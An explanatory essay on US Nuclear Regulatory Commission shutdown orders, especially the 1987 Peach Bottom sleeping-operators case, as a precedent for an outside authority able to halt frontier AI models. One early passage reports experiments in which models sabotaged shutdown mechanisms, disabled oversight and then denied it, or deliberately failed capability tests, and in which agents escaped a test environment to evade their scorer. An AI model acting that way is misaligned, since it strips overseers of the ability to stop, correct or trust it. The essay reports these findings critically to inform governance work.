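# Nuclear Regulatory Commission shutdown orders as a precedent for an outside authority to shut down AI

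## Why look to a nuclear regulator for lessons on shutting down AI?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial nuclear power plants. Private companies run most of these plants, and the NRC can order any of them to stop a reactor without the company's consent. Academics and members of Congress have proposed giving a public body comparable power over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An external shutdown authority is a body outside a company with the legal power to make the company stop its system. The NRC has been one since 1975, and its orders, letters and internal memoranda show how its officials have used this power and, in one well-documented case, how they decided against using it.

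### The case for deciding outside the developer

A company loses money when it withdraws a model it is selling. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out how an AI developer might pull back a dangerous model after release. Their measures range from blocking single users, through limits on how often people may use the model and for what, to full shutdown. They expected shutdown to be the most damaging. Products that customers had built on the model would break, and those customers might move to a competitor. The developer's income and reputation would suffer, and a cautious company could fall behind less cautious ones. In two early cases, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its language model Galactica after three days. But few other products yet depended on either, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less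 willing to withdraw a model once many other firms' software relied on it. Most of their remedies are preparations inside the company. They list regulatory oversight as one possible support, alongside industry standards and financial incentives.

The sums at stake have grown since then. The Information estimated that the developer Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate and argues that capital committed years ahead is a bet on speed, and that each company can slow only itself. It says that the companies build and decide, while independent evaluators may look and warn but cannot stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues eventually want a supervisor with the power to stop the companies, but as a first step they propose that each laboratory publish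 who inside it can say no, with a contract and then a law to follow.

Money is only part of the problem, because a capable model may also influence the people and tests that judge it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) collects the evidence. In one set of experiments, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In other experiments, models switched off their oversight and denied it afterwards, or deliberately failed tests of dangerous abilities. In July 2026, agents under test at the developer OpenAI broke out of their test environment and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. Perez cautions that the experimental dilemmas are artificial, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios put the rate for resisting shutdown at about 16%.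 Even so, a developer judging its own model has a financial motive to interpret the evidence favorably, and the evidence itself may be unsound. Moving the decision outside the company addresses the financial motive, but an outside body would still have to interpret the same evidence.

A lack of authority explains only some of the cases in which harmful AI systems kept running. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% of them nothing stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually intervene in practice, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and other systems that act on their own, the technical means were mostly missing, and a regulator's order would not have supplied them. No American law written for AI gives anyone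 the power to halt a running system, and when the US government moved against two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a developer to restrict or shut down a model if the Secretary determines that a serious incident has occurred. Such incidents include at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, and a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down. A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The bill has sponsors from both parties (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but Congress had not passed it as of October 2026.

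A serious argument against giving an outside authority the power to shut down AI is that the developer knows its model best. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that leading developers often know more than their customers about how evaluations work, how abilities grow with scale and what the signs of catastrophic risk look like. A developer can also act before a dangerous function spreads. The paper objects to giving developers the final say because they would have "authority without consequence". A developer does not live with the full effects of each use of its model, and may misjudge whether a particular use is acceptable. The paper is concerned with the businesses that deploy models, but both objections also apply to a public regulator, which will usually know less than the developer and does not bear the losses when the system stops.

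The NRC has faced the same problem for half a century, because it must decide whether to shut down plants that their operators know better than it does. In its own account of nuclear regulation, the NRC says that primary responsibility for safety lies with its licensees, the companies that run the plants. Those companies employ the engineers, keep the maintenance records and work with the reactors every day.

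### Where the NRC came from

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. During the 1960s critics charged that its rules on radiation protection, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC's own history, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC and a separate energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). Congress was worried that a body with a stake in a technology's success would be slow to restrain it, and people now have the same worry about AI developers. The Atomic Energy Commission was itself a public agency, so giving a public agency the power to shut down AI would not necessarily resolve that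 worry.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has ever used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". Most of the stop authorities proposed for AI are still claims by this standard. The NRC has used its authority, issuing signed and dated shutdown orders that angered operators.

### What stopping a reactor involves

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The uranium is in ceramic pellets sealed inside long metal tubes, and several thousand or more of these tubes make up the core. Water flows past the tubes as the coolant and carries the heat away to make steam, which turns a turbine and generator. The core and water sit inside a steel container called the pressure vessel. Its walls are many centimetres thick because the water is at about 70 to 150 times atmospheric pressure, depending on the design. A hole in the vessel or its attached pipes lets the coolant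 escape.

Operators can halt the chain reaction within seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, but the fuel keeps producing heat for much longer because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. This heat is 6 or 7% of full power in the first moments and still around half a per cent a day later. Pumps must therefore keep water moving through the reactor even after it stops producing electricity. If the coolant drains away and the emergency systems fail to replace it, the fuel overheats and its metal tubes fail, which engineers call core damage. This happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A plant's core damage frequency is the estimated chance per year of core damage there.

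A plant is in cold shutdown when the chain reaction has stopped and the coolant is below its normal boiling point, so workers can release the pressure and open the reactor vessel. Some inspections are possible only then. Operators already shut plants down this way every 18 to 24 months to replace part of the fuel and do repairs and checks that can't be done while the plant is running. An operator that hears of a possible fault will want to wait for the next refuelling outage, and the regulator then has to decide whether to allow the delay.

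Reactor owners are tempted to delay a shutdown because an unplanned one is expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour. During a shutdown, the owner must still pay wages and repay loans, and a utility with customers to supply must buy replacement electricity. The owners of Peach Bottom, Millstone and Davis-Besse all faced these kinds of costs, which is the main reason their conduct is relevant to AI developers.

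### Who makes the decision inside the NRC

Five commissioners head the NRC. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, staggered so that one expires each June. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the President picks one as chairman. The commissioners make policy, issue orders and judge legal disputes, while a career staff runs the agency from day to day under an Executive Director for Operations. The NRC's *Office of the Executive Director for Operations* describes the director as the agency's chief operational officer. Career staff make up nearly all of the NRC's roughly 3,000 employees. Under the Executive Director, the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation oversees the power reactors, and four regional offices carry out inspections and enforcement. A decision by the NRC can therefore come from a vote of the political appointees or from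 one civil servant's signature.

The NRC observes each plant most closely through its resident inspectors, who are stationed there full time. The programme began in 1978. According to a 2022 NRC description, each plant has at least two resident inspectors, who visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from the workforce. They usually live nearby. To keep them from growing too close to plant employees, the NRC limits each posting to seven years and discourages them from socialising with those employees. Their duties don't make them experts on every component, and no one can see some parts of a reactor while it is running.

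The NRC's Inspector General audits the agency and investigates its conduct. The Inspector General works under the chairman's general supervision but has separate staff, contracts and budget, and reports to Congress as well as to the chairman. The office dates from 15 April 1989, so the NRC had no inspector general to examine the Peach Bottom order of 1987. The decisions at Millstone and Davis-Besse came later, so the documentary record on them is richer.

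The NRC of late 2026 also differs from the agency that made the decisions of 1987 to 2001. In a letter of 18 September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) noted that the NRC had completed a reorganisation and was revising its rules wholesale, with 27 rulemakings under way. The committee questioned whether the NRC had considered the combined effect of these changes on safety and independent oversight.

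### Three decisions

On 31 March 1987, the NRC's Executive Director, Victor Stello, ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after allegations that control room operators routinely slept on duty. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, recounts the case in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. Between 1996 and 1999, the NRC kept reactors at Millstone in Connecticut, which had already stopped, from restarting until the operator met its conditions. In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse in Ohio for an inspection, then dropped it. A few months later, workers found severe corrosion in the top of the reactor's pressure vessel.

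Ordering a running plant to stop and keeping a stopped plant shut are different acts, and an authority could be good at one and bad at the other. Officials who order a running plant to stop must be ready to defend the interruption and its cost. Once a plant is down, the operator has to make the case for restarting it. If officials draft a shutdown order but never issue it, they have no interruption to defend. In this case, few outsiders might ever have asked about the draft if not for the corrosion.

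### How much a precedent can prove

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Much of this literature concerns the atomic bomb, rivalry between states, or international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A newer group of works examines domestic safety regulation, including the structure and powers of the NRC. Their recommendations include a single outside oversight body with deep technical expertise, and a requirement that developers show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Hatz's account of this group does not mention shutdown orders.

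Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite the differences critics point to, which he accepts: AI is software and moves fast, private firms led its development whereas governments led early nuclear work, and there is no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. When scholars tested the idea of an "IAEA for AI", they found that methods for tracking nuclear material would struggle with software. This led several of them to focus on the chips that AI runs on, which are physical and come from few suppliers. Differences can be informative about shutdown in the same way. If a resident inspector's access to the control room turns out to have mattered at Peach Bottom, and an AI company has no equivalent room, then the designer of a shutdown system for AI would know to find a substitute for that access.

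The nuclear record can show how officials use a shutdown power in practice: who decides, how much evidence they want first, how the operator's costs enter the argument, and what it takes to restart a plant. It cannot show that the same power would work on AI. Hatz passes on two cautions from historians of the early nuclear age, that we cannot see what would otherwise have happened and that a single case may mislead. Both apply here. Nobody can know what would have happened if Peach Bottom had kept operating in 1987, so nobody can prove that the shutdown order prevented an accident. The best-documented decisions also tend to be the ones that went wrong, because those bring investigators, so counting failures in the surviving files is a poor way to judge how often the NRC gets it right.

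## How can the NRC stop a reactor, and how often has it done so?

The NRC has several ways to stop a reactor, while the AI Kill Switch Act would rely on one, an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security. Some reactor shutdowns follow automatically from the plant's design or its licence, and others begin with a request. The table lists the NRC's tools in rough order of severity.

| Tool | Who acts | What it takes | Does it bind? | When the operator can contest it |
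|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | The plant's protection system | A measurement past a fixed limit | It happens by itself | Never |
| Shutdown under the licence | The operator | A breach of the technical specifications that lasts too long | Yes | Beforehand, by asking the NRC for leave to keep running |
| Bulletin | An NRC headquarters office | A possible problem at several plants | The operator must reply, but need not do what the NRC asks | In its reply |
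| Demand for information | A senior NRC official | Doubt about whether an order is necessary | The operator must reply | In its reply |
| Confirmatory action letter | Usually the head of an NRC regional office | The operator's agreement | Not by itself | Before agreeing |
| Confirmatory order | A senior NRC official | The operator's written consent | Yes | Before consenting |
| Immediately effective order | A senior NRC official or the commissioners | A violation or hazard, and a reason not to wait | Yes, at once | Afterwards, normally within 20 days |
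| Suspension or revocation of the licence | A senior NRC official or the commissioners | A serious breach, or facts that would have prevented the licence | Yes | Normally before it takes effect |

### Stopping without an order

Every power reactor has instruments that trigger the control rods when a measurement such as pressure or power passes a fixed limit. The reactor's licence also sets limits, called technical specifications, that work more slowly. They list the equipment that must be working and how long the reactor may run without it. If an emergency pump fails, the operator may have three days to repair it. If the pump is still broken after that, the reactor must shut down within hours. The NRC made this decision when it approved the licence, so nobody there has to make it on the day. An operator that expects to miss such a deadline can ask to keep running. Under its current enforcement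 policy, the NRC (2025) may allow this if the breach is not significant for risk.

Limits of this kind cover only failures that somebody foresaw and can detect. No automatic shutdown at Peach Bottom depended on whether the operators were awake, and no instrument can detect a mistake in the calculations behind a pipe support. For such problems, NRC officials have to gather information first, often by sending a bulletin to many operators at once. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a 2001 bulletin in which the NRC asked the operators of Davis-Besse and similar plants to inspect certain tubes for cracks by 31 December, or to justify why the plants were safe enough without the inspection. Workers can do this inspection only with the reactor off, so the NRC was in effect asking the operators to shut down by that date. The NRC can also send a demand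 for information to a particular company and use the answer to decide whether to issue an order.

A confirmatory action letter records what an operator has agreed with the NRC to do, such as keeping a reactor shut down until a repair is finished. The NRC expects operators to keep these promises and will consider issuing an order if they don't. A confirmatory order makes the same kind of agreement legally binding. Under the current rule on orders (eCFR, *Orders*), an operator that consents in writing gives up its right to a hearing and to review by the commissioners or a court, and the order has the same force as one issued after a full hearing.

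GAO found that the NRC had no guidance specifically for deciding whether a plant should shut down. GAO recommended that the NRC write some, but the NRC disagreed.

### Orders that take effect before a hearing

The NRC's power to issue orders comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 161 authorises orders that the agency considers necessary to protect health and minimise danger to life or property, including orders on how a facility operates. Section 186 allows the NRC to revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, for a breach of the licence or the agency's rules, or because it has learned something that would have led it to refuse the licence originally. In cases of extreme importance to public safety or national defence, the NRC may also enter a plant and run it, compensating the owner.

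Section 186 also requires the NRC to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, when it revokes a licence. Under that law, an agency must give a licence holder written notice and a chance to put things right before suspending or revoking its licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The NRC and its predecessor have had a rule for immediately effective orders since 1962, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), a notice amending that rule.

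The NRC can order a reactor to shut down under section 2.202 of its regulations. Officials must state in the order what violation, potentially hazardous condition or other fact justifies it. Because a potentially hazardous condition is sufficient grounds, they can act even if the operator has broken no rule. The operator has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. The order ordinarily takes effect only after any hearing. Officials can make it effective immediately if they find that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was wilful, and they must give their reasons.

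An operator can ask a presiding officer, who hears the case within the NRC, to lift an order's immediate effect, but must produce evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC staff must then persuade the presiding officer that "adequate evidence" supports both the order and the need for it to take effect immediately. In 2005 an NRC licensing board, a tribunal within the agency, defined this as reliable, probative and substantial evidence that need not be preponderant, so the staff can keep a reactor shut for the time being without proving that its case is more likely than not to be right. The staff has five days to respond to the operator's motion. When the NRC revised the procedure in 1992, it expected a ruling generally within 15 days.

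The reactor stays shut while the operator challenges the order. Under the eCFR text, the presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering the motion, and a ruling against the staff has no effect until the commissioners act on it. The AI Kill Switch Act would likewise make a developer comply first. At the illustrative $960,000 a day for a large reactor, 15 days of argument would cost an operator $14.4 million in lost sales even if it won, which gives operators a strong reason to negotiate.

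Under the NRC's 2025 policy, the Executive Director, the responsible deputies and the head of the enforcement office can issue orders over violations, and the head of the reactor office can issue orders that don't involve a specific violation. The commissioners must receive written notice before every enforcement order. The staff also needs the commissioners' advance approval if stopping the plant would itself affect public safety and that effect must be weighed against the danger of letting the plant run, as could happen if a region needed its electricity during extreme weather.

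### Adequate protection and the operator's costs

Section 182(a) of the Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" but sets no numerical limit. The NRC presumes that a plant meeting its requirements provides adequate protection, and it asks for "reasonable assurance" of this, which is less than certainty. If an unforeseen hazard emerges, or a known one turns out to be much more likely than anyone thought, the NRC can demand more than its existing rules require.

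Breaking a rule doesn't automatically lead to a shutdown. Under the policy, officials may demand an immediate stop if a violation is so serious that protection is no longer adequate. They may also do so if the violation shows that the operator's controls have failed so badly that officials doubt the company can run the plant safely, so a company can lose permission to run a reactor even when its equipment is in good order.

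The courts considered whether the NRC may weigh an operator's costs in a dispute over backfits, which are changes the NRC requires at plants it has already licensed. A 1985 rule allowed a backfit only if it substantially increased protection and the benefit justified the cost, including the cost of downtime. The NRC exempted backfits necessary for adequate protection, but in explaining the rule it said the cost test would apply whenever it adopted a new interpretation of adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider costs in backfit decisions.

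The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument but struck down the rule. Mikva (1987) wrote for the court in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that, under the Act, the NRC must decide which precautions are necessary for adequate protection and impose them "regardless of costs". The NRC may also order improvements beyond that level, and for those it may weigh costs and even apply a strict cost-benefit test. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version in July 1989 (ELR, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, 1989). According to the NRC's summary of the amended rule, costs also don't count when it is making operators comply with existing requirements.

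Once the NRC concludes that protection is inadequate, it cannot lawfully leave the reactor running to spare the operator lost income. But Mikva acknowledged that the word "adequate" implies some discretion, and an official who worries about the cost of a shutdown may be slower to find that a plant has fallen below the standard. A court would struggle to detect this, because the official need never mention money.

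### The orders of 1979

On 13 March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered the operators of five reactors to put them in cold shutdown within 48 hours. The reactors were Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the same computer program at all five to calculate how much stress an earthquake would put on pipes in safety systems. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains what was wrong with the program.

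The program let loads from different directions of shaking cancel out, which could make a pipe look much safer than it was. If one direction put a load of 3 units on a pipe and another put 4 units on it the opposite way, the program would calculate a load of only 1 unit. Engineers cannot count on the two peaks arriving together and offsetting each other, so they should either add the sizes of the loads, which gives 7, or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5.

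The NRC took more than four months from the first report of a problem to learn this. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a chronology in June 1979 (NRC 1979). On 26 October 1978, Beaver Valley's operator reported excessive stress in some pipes, after a check prompted by valves that were heavier than their drawings stated. Within days, an NRC inspector asked whether the error might affect other systems or other plants. The operator then said that its first report had been wrong, and in December, relying on Stone & Webster's information, it reported that corrective action was complete. The NRC staff learned how the program combined loads only on 8 March 1979. They spent the next few days checking designs at Stone & Webster's offices, and on 13 March Harold Denton, the head of the NRC's reactor office, signed the orders.

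Denton ordered the plants to shut down because the calculation that supported their safety was invalid. He had no evidence that any pipe was about to break, and he did not wait for proof that the pipes were too weak. In the orders for Surry, the NRC said that an earthquake could cause damage widespread enough to compromise the protection that backup safety systems provide. The operators had to give reasons, or "show cause", why they should not redo the calculations, make any necessary modifications and keep the plants shut in the meantime.

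Witnesses for Stone & Webster told congressional committees that milder measures would have been enough. In his letter, Hendrie rejected three of them. Running the reactors at lower power would not reduce the temperature or pressure in the pipes, so the stresses would be the same. An earthquake watch was impractical because nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately. More staff might help after an earthquake, but nobody could readily establish how much.

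The NRC acknowledged the operators' losses, but not as a reason to keep the reactors running. Denton (1979) told two members of the public in June that the NRC was "mindful" of the economic hardship and was working to avoid unnecessary delay. By then it had lifted only the order for Maine Yankee, on 24 May, after 72 days. The NRC also considered arguments for keeping that plant shut on other grounds, including an alleged lack of a suitable evacuation plan. It held that the plant could restart once the issues in the order were resolved, unless another safety concern would justify a shutdown by itself.

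Devanney says in *without regard to economic and social*, a critical account, that the orders took 4.025 gigawatts offline. This figure covers all five reactors, but at most three were running when the orders came on 13 March. Surry 2 was already down for steam generator repairs, and Beaver Valley's operator had suspended operation on 9 March. In April the NRC sent a bulletin to all plants to find out whether other programs had similar errors. According to Hendrie, about two dozen operating plants had used some form of the method, half of them extensively. The NRC called for plans to recheck the plants' equipment and upgrade it where necessary, so a similar error led to an order at some plants and a bulletin at others.

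The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March brought more orders. Babcock & Wilcox had designed the damaged reactor, and the NRC feared that the company's other reactors might lose cooling in a similar way. In May the NRC issued confirmatory orders covering Oconee, Rancho Seco, Arkansas Nuclear One, Crystal River and Davis-Besse. These orders made binding the operators' agreements to shut the reactors down, or keep them shut, until they had completed changes that included a more reliable emergency water supply and extra training. In July the NRC ordered the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had been down for refuelling, to stay shut. It did not restart until October 1985.

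### In what sense Peach Bottom was new

Time's *Wake Me If It's a Meltdown* called the 1987 Peach Bottom order "the first such action". *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, from the local group TMIA, calls it the "first and only occasion" on which the NRC ordered a nuclear plant to shut down. If Time meant any shutdown order, both are wrong because of the March 1979 shutdowns, which Time itself had reported in *Five Eastern nuclear plants are turned off for safety checks*.

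In July 1983, the NRC also ordered five reactors to shut down within 30 days so that inspectors could look for cracks in cooling pipes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*, the four commissioners then in office made the decision themselves after experts told them that at least 11 other reactors had cracked pipes. An anonymous source quoted in NZPA's *N-reactors must close* said that the NRC had repeatedly asked the five operators to shut down voluntarily and that all had refused.

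The 1979 and 1983 orders concerned the design or condition of equipment. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) explains that the agency ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because control room staff had slept on duty and their managers knew or should have known. This appears to be the first time the NRC shut down a plant because of how its staff behaved.

The NRC has rarely ordered reactors to shut down. Excluding orders that operators consented to, its actions of March 1979, July 1983 and March 1987 covered at most nine reactors that were still running. That count leaves out one of Peach Bottom's two reactors, which was already down for refuelling.

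### Stopping before an order arrives

Long shutdowns have been much more common than shutdown orders. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (Lochbaum, 2006), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, counted 51 outages of a year or more since 1966. They occurred at 41 of the 130 power reactors licensed by 2006 and cost an estimated $82 billion in lost revenue, in 2005 dollars. Four followed events that damaged the plant, and 11 were for repairing or replacing a large component. In the other 36, the operator had to fix dozens or hundreds of problems that had built up over time. Only two of these 36 began on the date of one of the shutdown orders described above, both at Peach Bottom.

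Lochbaum sorted the outages by cause, not by who decided to stop. In most of the 36, the operator shut the reactor down itself, or had already done so because of a fault or for refuelling, and then kept it shut under pressure from the NRC. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, shut both its Sequoyah reactors in August 1985 because it could not show that their electrical equipment would survive an accident. At Salem in 1995 and Donald C. Cook in 1997, the operators stopped their reactors, and the NRC used confirmatory action letters to record what they had to do before restarting. These stops were legally voluntary, but the operators knew that the NRC could order a shutdown if they refused, as it had in 1983. By acting first, they kept some control over the timing and avoided a public order.

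Lochbaum blames the long outages partly on a regulator that let problems accumulate. He quotes Edwin Triner, an official at the NRC's predecessor, who warned in 1974 that "patterns of excessive tolerance" would make strong action harder later. Others point out that no American reactor had melted down since 1979. Lochbaum replies that New Orleans had also gone years without a disaster before Hurricane Katrina broke its levees. The number of long outages is good evidence that neither the operators nor the NRC dealt with these problems early, since fixing them took more than a year. It is weaker evidence about the NRC's overall performance, because problems that officials caught in time would have led to shorter outages or none.

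The count also covers only reactors that restarted, so it leaves out Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts that began operating around 1960. Decades of neutron bombardment had made its steel pressure vessel brittle, and engineers worried that a sudden rush of cold emergency water could crack it. In June 1991 the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to shut the plant, but the commissioners declined that summer. The NRC staff later recommended a shutdown, which led the owner to stop the reactor on 1 October without a shutdown order from the NRC. In February 1992 the owner announced that the plant would never reopen.

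## Why did the NRC close Peach Bottom within a week in 1987?

In 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down seven days after receiving a first tip. By comparison, the argument over Yankee Rowe's brittle pressure vessel lasted from June to October 1991. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran Peach Bottom's two reactors, each of about 1,100 megawatts, on the Susquehanna River in southern Pennsylvania.

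### From the tip to the order

On 24 March 1987 a confidential source called NRC headquarters to report that Peach Bottom's operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. The NRC's regional office near Philadelphia assigned inspectors to watch the control room around the clock until investigators could check the report. *Enforcement History* (Gallo, 1987) records that on 25 and 26 March investigators heard that people at every level of the shift were involved and that managers knew. Further interviews from 27 to 29 March confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty.

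The company had heard of the allegation by 26 March but had no names or times. The next day its vice-president for nuclear operations told the plant's managers to relieve anyone who appeared to be asleep at their post, suspend them immediately and recommend their dismissal.

The NRC delivered the order in person at 11:30 a.m. on 31 March, giving the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Operators began reducing power ten minutes after the order was delivered and reached cold shutdown at midnight. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling and had to stay down.

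The NRC based the order on three findings:

- For at least five months, control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.
- Shift supervisors and shift superintendents either knew and condoned this, or should have known and put a stop to it.
- The same was true of the plant managers above them.

Witnesses said that all three operators were once asleep while the shift supervisor read a magazine, and that another time the operators had all gathered around a computer game. They also said that a shift superintendent, the most senior person on duty, slept for an hour and a half. Operators had at times left the control room area unattended, as Stello told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988).

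### The inspector who nearly fell asleep

The evidence for the order came from interviews, not from the inspectors' watch. The watch meant the NRC could let Unit 3 run for a few more days while it checked the tip, because operators were unlikely to sleep with an inspector beside them.

The watch also led to an allegation against one of the inspectors. In May, a company lawyer told the NRC that an operator had reportedly woken an inspector twice during a night shift (Gutierrez, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, 1987). A janitor had also complained that two inspectors socialised with operators and drew them away from their panels.

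The NRC's Office of Inspector and Auditor, an internal unit that preceded the Inspector General, investigated both complaints. It interviewed the people on duty on the night of 29 to 30 March and obtained a computer log of when the inspectors entered and left the control room. The operator said he had twice seen the inspector's eyes close and had started talking to keep him awake, but he could not say that the inspector had slept. A shift supervisor had seen the inspector leaning back with his chin on his chest. The inspector said he had slouched in his chair, become very tired and left the room to revive himself, as his instructions allowed. According to the log, at least one of the two inspectors on duty was in the room for all but 27 minutes of the night.

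The office did not substantiate either allegation, but it concluded that the inspector had been "in danger of inadvertently falling asleep". The operators had an obvious reason to discredit the inspectors, but the log recorded only where the inspector was, not whether he was awake, and the office that cleared him was part of the NRC. By his own account, the inspector, who had been sent to watch for sleeping operators, had struggled to stay awake through one night shift. The regional office had expected inspectors to get tired, and had put two on each night shift partly so that one could relieve the other.

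### Why the evidence was enough

In its briefing papers, the NRC gave four "key points of decision": the sleeping was pervasive, it had gone on for a long time, many witnesses corroborated it, and managers knew about it but had been unable to correct it. Investigators could establish all four by interviewing people, whereas the NRC had needed months to understand the pipe-stress error of 1979.

Stello could also order the shutdown without estimating the chance of an accident. He needed to show only that he no longer had grounds for confidence in the plant's safety. The NRC usually presumes that a plant is safe, but that presumption depends on alert people in the control room keeping the plant within its requirements. In the order, which the Union of Concerned Scientists quotes, Stello reasoned that the company knew or should have known that its operators were unwilling or unable to follow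 the rules, and had failed to correct them. He therefore could not find reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, and he called continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety".

Stello's reasoning concerned whether the NRC could trust the company at all, so evidence that the equipment worked did little to counter it. A risk calculation might have made the decision harder. The automatic shutdown did not depend on the operators, and no one had found a serious fault in the equipment, so an engineer could have argued that a few more weeks of operation added little risk. The company's chairman, J. L. Everett, told staff on 3 April that the problem was some people's attitudes, not the condition of the plant. Four days later, the superintendent of operations wrote that the basic problem was the NRC's "perception of our casual attitude", and that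 it was unimportant whether the staff agreed with the NRC's view.

### Six years of warnings

The NRC acted quickly on the tip but had been slow to act on the plant. Gallo's list has 29 entries between April 1981 and the shutdown order, among them enforcement conferences, confirmatory action letters, an order to review the plant's procedures and these six fines:

| Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
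| March 1983 | $140,000 | Failings in radiation protection and plant operation |
| June 1983 | $40,000 | A breach of the containment, the barrier meant to hold in radioactive material |
| June 1984 | $30,000 | Heating the reactor too fast, an unplanned rise in pressure, and control rods that inserted too slowly |
| June 1985 | $25,000 | Poor radiation protection during pipe replacement |
| June 1986 | $200,000 | Withdrawing control rods in the wrong order during a start-up |
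| February 1987 | $50,000 | Dismissing a worker who had engaged in legally protected activity |

The fines totaled $485,000. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, electricity from one of the reactors would have sold for that much in about half a day. The law protects workers who report safety violations, and the last fine came six weeks before the tip, which may help explain why the source wanted confidentiality.

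An NRC inspector had already seen an operator apparently asleep at Peach Bottom in June 1985. Murley, then head of the NRC's reactor office, described the incident to Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988. During a night shift, the inspector found the Unit 3 operator in his chair with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied that he had been asleep and said he had been trying to make the inspector think he was. The NRC held a conference with the company and asked how it would prevent a recurrence, but took no enforcement action.

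In June 1986 the NRC's periodic assessment found that managers were doing little to improve operations and that staff were complacent about procedures. The Executive Director wrote to the company's chairman, a special team inspected the plant, and the company started an improvement programme. NRC and company officials met at the plant to discuss the programme on 19 December 1986 and 20 February 1987. The NRC later found that operators had been sleeping on duty throughout this period.

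Each warning produced a penalty or a promise, and none by itself seemed to call for a shutdown. GAO reported in 1987 that the NRC lacked guidelines to tell utilities when safety or management problems were severe enough to warrant one. Maryland also thought the company had promised a great deal and not delivered, according to NRC notes for a briefing of state officials in April 1987.

The resident inspectors did not report the sleeping. Murley said that Peach Bottom had three of them, while most plants with two reactors had two, yet the NRC learned of at least five months of sleeping from a telephone call. The most likely reason is that the operators slept mainly at night and, according to GAO, the NRC did not permit inspections without advance notice until after the shutdown. The inspector who caught the operator in 1985 was in the control room during a night shift. Stationing inspectors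 at a plant helps little if their hours are predictable, and the same would be true of evaluators stationed at an AI company.

### Two years to restart

Before Philadelphia Electric could propose to run either reactor, it had to submit a detailed plan for NRC approval. In its first plan, in August 1987, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, delays in training replacement operators, an outdated station culture and a head office that had been slow to recognise the problems. The NRC staff deferred their review in October. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the company had not dealt with its inability to find and fix its own problems, and had not connected its proposed tasks to the causes it named. In a revised plan, completed in February 1988, the company drew nine problems from the shutdown order, traced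 them to four causes and set out actions for each.

The company also replaced the whole chain of operations managers at the plant, moved its nuclear work into a separate organisation, and put a vice-president on site. Managers with engineering degrees and operator's licences took over the shifts. In January 1988 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, sent the company's board a severe report. It called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert. By the end of March the chairman and the president had left.

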